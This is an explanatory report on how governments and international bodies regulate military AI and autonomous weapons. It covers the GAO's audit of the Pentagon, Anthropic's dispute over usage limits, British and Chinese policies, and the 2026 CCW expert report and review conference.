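The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined how such rules work in practice. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR story, summarises the GAO's report of 14 October 2026. The auditors surveyed ten officials, each working on a different one of more than 300 AI projects. Some of the projects identify targets automatically, and others process surveillance or improve tactical decisions.

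Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using their project in operations. That isn't necessarily bad, since a team that looks for risks will usually find some. It is more worrying that four said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's six "responsible AI" principles, and that three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment. Without monitoring, nobody would notice that a new parcel drone had reduced a probability from 91% to 17%.

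Ten projects are too few to describe the whole department. Even if the GAO had picked them at random, four out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 12% to 74%. Some of the projects were also at an early stage, when teams might reasonably not have decided how to monitor them.

The principles come from a 2021 memorandum, and the director of the review pointed out that they are not binding. The office that helps teach them had permission to hire ten people but had filled only three posts by February 2026. The GAO recommended that the Pentagon fix the understaffing and define its oversight office's duties more clearly. The Pentagon agreed but had done neither by 22 October.

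Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued in January that moving too slowly on military AI was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". Like the delegation rule, his argument takes into account the loss from waiting. But the loss from waiting twenty seconds while a missile approaches is fairly easy to estimate, whereas the loss from testing a new targeting program for another six months depends on whether a war starts in that time and whether the program would help.

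On 30 September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the armed forces' drone efforts under one headquarters. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the command should begin operating by 1 October 2027. Its mission statement focuses on building cheap unmanned systems quickly and winning the "cost exchange", which means spending less on each weapon than the enemy spends on countering it. A one-page memo would not be expected to set safety rules, but the new command will presumably apply whatever version of the directive exists by then to far more weapons than the reviewers handle now.

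### The dispute with Anthropic

A supplier can also limit how armed forces use its software. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, provides AI tools on the Pentagon's classified networks, and the military used them in operations against Iran. According to the Bloomberg report on NDTV, the company fell out with the Pentagon because it held that the technology isn't yet reliable enough for what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called "fully autonomous weapons", and that people should make the final decision to use force.

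If tests showed that a model made fewer and less harmful mistakes than officers, the first objection would no longer apply, but the second would. Anthropic probably knows more than outsiders about how its models fail, so its doubts about reliability are worth taking seriously. Its view about the final decision is moral and political, and a software company has no special expertise in such questions.

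The Pentagon wanted to be free to use the models for any lawful purpose. It argued that the law and its own policies should set the limits, not a private company's contract. This is a reasonable position for an elected government, because officers can't plan around restrictions that a supplier might change. The argument would be more convincing if those policies contained a standard of reliability that someone could check. The department told Bloomberg that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. If so, Anthropic's limit would have restricted it little at the time, although the April doctrine suggests that the limit could matter in future.

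In early 2026, the department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company challenged the label in court. In June, Bloomberg still described Anthropic as supplying the classified networks and mentioned no settlement. It is unclear whether the two sides have settled since.

A supplier's refusal is a weak form of regulation because it applies only to that company's products. The Pentagon can buy a less cautious company's model or build its own. The refusal could make matters worse if the replacement were less reliable.

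### Britain and China

*Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, a 2022 policy paper from Britain's Ministry of Defence, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can mean a person supervising the weapon in real time or setting its operating limits beforehand. The British policy is therefore about as flexible as the American one, and a gun on automatic could satisfy both, but the British policy is more open about the fact that limits set in advance can count.

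In a working paper submitted to the CCW talks in 2022, China instead divided autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. It listed five features of unacceptable weapons: they are lethal, operate without human intervention throughout a task, can't be stopped once they start, kill indiscriminately, and learn from their surroundings in ways that go beyond what people expect. Acceptable weapons stay under human control, and people can suspend them at any time.

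A weapon apparently needs all five features on the Chinese list to be unacceptable. A drone that hunts people without supervision would fall outside the definition if it had a working off switch, or if its software never changed after it left the factory. It is hard to think of a weapon meeting all five conditions that an army would want. Britain's requirement covers many more weapons but is less demanding.

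During preparations for the November conference, both governments praised the experts' work and asked for a new mandate that others could accept, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript. Neither demanded a treaty in its statement.

### The text that the experts adopted

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 agreement with 128 member states. Its protocols restrict weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Members have discussed autonomous weapons there since 2014. From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts spent 30 days in formal meetings on the "elements of an instrument", meaning material that could later go into a treaty or something weaker.

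The group officially adopted its report on Friday 4 September 2026. Delegates were still arguing that evening, so the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, proposed to "stop the clock", and they finished in the early hours of Saturday. The report is not binding, but it is valuable because the United States, Russia, China and the supporters of a treaty all accepted the same wording.

#### Which weapons it covers

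The December 2025 draft of the *Rolling text* by the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) described a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons and technology that together can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening. The description did not mention artificial intelligence, so a system that follows a fixed rule could qualify, as could one that uses a neural network. A weapon still qualifies if an operator sets the target's parameters.

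Before the group adopted the final version, in den Bosch put two explanations on record, which appear in an automatic United Nations transcript. The first was that the definition depends on what a system can do. Some states had wanted it to depend on the system's intended purpose or main function, but the group did not accept this. Under the chair's reading, a Patriot battery would count even when its crew authorises every shot, because it also has an automatic mode. The Altius drone would count however its operator used it. This stops a weapon from moving in and out of the rules whenever someone changes a setting.

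He also explained that a "specific group of targets" means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have chosen, such as a particular enemy formation. If they specify only a category and the weapon selects which objects in it to attack, the weapon counts as autonomous. A drone sent to attack eight tanks that an officer has seen beside a bridge would apparently fall outside the definition, while one sent to attack any tank in the valley would fall inside it. This resembles the American distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. It is a sensible distinction, because the officer at the bridge knows much more about what the drone will hit than an officer who sends one to search the valley.

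The definition excludes software that only recommends targets, however much officers rely on it. Head Topics' *Verhandlungen über Killer-Roboter*, a repost of a German news report, notes that the definition leaves out the use of AI to select targets in Gaza. The definition also wouldn't have covered the strike in Minab, which people ordered after trusting a database.

#### What it says about people

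The December draft stated that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed to make sure that the use and effects of these weapons comply with international law. It listed several ways to achieve this:

- A responsible chain of command operates the weapon, and a person assesses the legal obligations.
- The people responsible can anticipate and control its effects, including by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
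- The system can't significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, for example by learning during the mission.
- People can deactivate it in time, or it can deactivate or destroy itself.
- It operates within a defined perimeter and only against military objects.

The limit on engagements is one of the most useful items because it restricts how many times a system can repeat a mistake. If a drone misclassifies a type of bus as a troop carrier but may attack only twice before someone checks the results, it can hit at most two buses. Without a limit, it could keep attacking those buses until it ran out of ammunition.

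The wording changed before adoption, and Türkiye's delegate and the chair both spoke afterwards of "control and human judgment" instead of "human judgement and control". The new order may matter because "human" no longer clearly applies to "control", and a boundary programmed into the software is a form of control even if nobody is watching when the weapon reaches it. According to in den Bosch, the adopted report specifies how people exercise this control and judgement, so it probably keeps some of the December list.

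Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final text from the Geneva talks dropped references to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The text also referred to international humanitarian law where an earlier version had covered all international law. Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for insisting on weaker wording. The United States wanted flexibility on how people exercise judgement, according to The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*.

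A system can be predictable or reliable without being both. One that mistakes buses for troop carriers three times in ten is unreliable, but if engineers know about the fault, a commander can predict the failure and keep the system away from bus routes. A system that fails once in 1,000 uses, for reasons nobody understands, is reliable but unpredictable. The commander can't avoid its failures, although an enemy might find out how to cause them. Traceability means investigators can reconstruct how the system reached a decision. The Senate committee's draft would require much the same thing by mandating records of target selection, even though American diplomats were among those asking for looser wording in Geneva.

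The adopted report requires that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of a weapon in different circumstances. According to a United Nations transcript, one delegation argued during the negotiations for keeping the word "anticipated", because the law judges attackers on what they could expect at the time and doesn't demand perfect prediction. That is a fair reading of the law, since an artillery officer doesn't commit a crime whenever a shell lands somewhere unexpected. But a commander's expectation that no civilians will die needs a basis, and it may lack one if there is no record of how the weapon performed in similar conditions.

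The chair had a more respectable reason for cutting an earlier paragraph, which told states to refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that can't comply with the law. Some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might have weakened duties that states already have, as he explained in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Austria and Brazil regretted the cut. However, the paragraph's December version let states keep small numbers of prohibited weapons for training and countermeasures, which participants in a January consultation had already called a loophole, according to Acheson (2026) in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*.

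States can also agree on a text but interpret it differently. Türkiye accepted the report but declared that the report's references to control do not require constant, direct human control at every phase of use. It also said that the text does not rule out autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person has already authorised. If other governments take the same view, an order that a captain gave the previous day could count as the required human control. That might be adequate for a gun at sea but far from adequate for a drone over a town.

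### The Review Conference of November 2026

CCW members hold a review conference every five years, most recently in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, according to Khaama Press's *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots had jointly appealed for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol (Human Rights Watch, 2026).

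After some delegations objected to "negotiate", members agreed to the weaker "develop" for an instrument on autonomous weapons, as Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports. A group of experts has two years to do the work and recommend what legal form the result should take. Anews quotes Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, as saying that a binding instrument "is still open; it's not closed".

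The conference left most of the important matters undecided, including whether the instrument will be binding. Its members have yet to agree which weapons to prohibit and which only to regulate, or whether to prohibit weapons that target people. The mandate does not guarantee an agreement at the end of the two years.

#### Who wants what

Russia opposes new restrictions. Its delegate told the preparatory meeting in September that he saw no convincing argument for them, that existing law already applies, and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war. He called human control important but wanted each state to choose its form, according to the United Nations transcript. The claim about reducing harm is similar to Ronald Arkin's, and it may be true of some weapons. But if each state chooses its own form of control and doesn't have to describe it, other states can't tell whether humans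 control its weapons at all.

Russia also used the rules of procedure to obstruct the conference. According to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years*, Russia's objections forced the cancellation of some formal meetings, and members could not review how well states had carried out the existing protocols.

The United States also rejects binding international rules and prefers national guidelines. It asked for five years instead of two, according to Head Topics. A government can write detailed guidelines for its own weapons and improve them quickly, but it can also weaken them quickly. The American directive is under revision now.

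Supporters of a treaty think existing law leaves gaps in accountability because it places duties on states and people, not on machines. In den Bosch described both views to Reuters in March (The Straits Times' *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*). The opponents are right that an indiscriminate weapon is already illegal. But the law doesn't specify how much testing a particular weapon needs, or over what area and for how many hours it can operate, to be lawful. A treaty could specify some of this, but it would add very little if it only repeated the existing principles.

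The count of supporting states varies with what they are asked to support. By September, 76 states had backed negotiations. Of these, 70 were CCW members, up from 66 in an August count by Stop Killer Robots (2026). Around 100 countries wanted binding rules at the conference. In October, 163 states voted in a United Nations committee for a resolution that called for negotiating an instrument. That vote commits a government to much less than accepting a particular text would. The 70 CCW members that backed negotiations make up 55% of the membership, but the CCW works by consensus, so one member's objection can stop a decision that the other 127 want.

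Some governments, including Germany, take a position between the two camps. Germany told the news site heise online that it would join negotiations on a binding protocol but might also support another kind of mandate. It favours banning weapons that operate entirely outside human control and regulating the rest, and it considers the 2028 deadline important.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) said that the conference had missed an opportunity. It wants a treaty that prohibits unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly. Its August working paper (ICRC, 2026) also proposed restricting other autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks and missiles, which are military however they are used. A warehouse becomes a lawful target only if fighters use it, for example to store rockets. The proposal would therefore keep autonomous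 weapons from attacking the kind of building where sensors are most likely to mislead them, but still allow missile defence.

Stop Killer Robots called the result a "watered-down mandate". It wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, and any that people can't meaningfully control, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The UN human rights office says that, without a prohibition, such weapons could become easier for armed groups and criminal organisations to get. A treaty wouldn't bind criminals, but it could mean fewer factories making the weapons and fewer stockpiles to steal them from.

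Supporters could also negotiate elsewhere, as states did for the bans on anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. They could then agree on stricter rules without Russian or American consent. But the countries most likely to use the weapons would probably stay out, and members might leave when they felt threatened, as several European countries recently left the landmine treaty because of Russia. A stricter treaty without the main military powers might still be worth having if it discouraged banks from financing the weapons and suppliers from selling parts for them, but it would do little in a war between those powers.

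### What the rules test

The table compares four sets of rules by the conditions that matter most when a person hands a decision to a weapon. A dash means the text, or the published account of it, has no separate test for that condition. The third row describes the December 2025 draft because the experts later removed some of its wording.

| Rules | Predictable effects | Reliability | Time and place | Type of target | Ability to intervene |
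|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Realistic testing | Testing, with no maximum failure rate | Engagement must end within the intended time and area | Some defences against objects skip senior review | Operators can deactivate it |
| Senate committee's draft | Must work "as anticipated" | Must "minimize failures" | – | – | Termination and manual control |
| CCW draft of December 2025 | Users can anticipate and limit effects | Testing and evaluation | Limits on duration, area and number of engagements | Military objects only | Timely deactivation or self-destruction |
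| Red Cross proposals | Ban on unpredictable weapons | – | Limits on duration and area | No people, only military objectives by nature | Supervision and timely deactivation |

Limits of time, place and target are the easiest conditions to check. An investigator can establish that a drone flew outside its permitted area or attacked a person. Checking predictability and reliability requires testing, and only the state that owns the weapon is likely to have the results. The December draft listed testing among the things states "should" do "in addition to their legal obligations". In March, Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026) asked for that phrase to be removed.

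None of the rules requires comparing the weapon with the officer it would replace. A system could pass every test in the table and still make more harmful mistakes than the officer, or fail one, perhaps because engineers can't fully explain its errors, and still kill fewer civilians.

The rules also don't require anyone to measure false alarms where a weapon will be used. A gun with the same error rate raises far more false alarms beside a busy airport than at a desert base, and reliability tests on a range would not show the difference.

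All four sets of rules require some way to intervene, but none requires a test of how often people use it correctly, such as planting known errors in exercises. Under the December draft, states were to prevent and mitigate automation bias "as much as possible", which an army could satisfy with an hour's lecture.

The rules also don't require anyone to test what happens when two automated forces meet, because each government reviews only its own weapons. The December draft's limit on the number of engagements would help, but a limit of ten per drone would still allow a hundred drones a thousand engagements, so the limit would need to cover the whole force.

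Governments have had reasons to avoid numerical limits. No single failure rate would suit both a gun on the open sea and a drone over a town, and a published threshold would help an enemy stay just below it. A rule could avoid both problems by requiring each armed force to set its own maximum false-alarm rate for each place, record it confidentially before activating the weapon, and check it again whenever the weapon moves. Other states couldn't verify the figure, but the force's own lawyers and auditors could, and after an accident investigators would know what risk the force had accepted.
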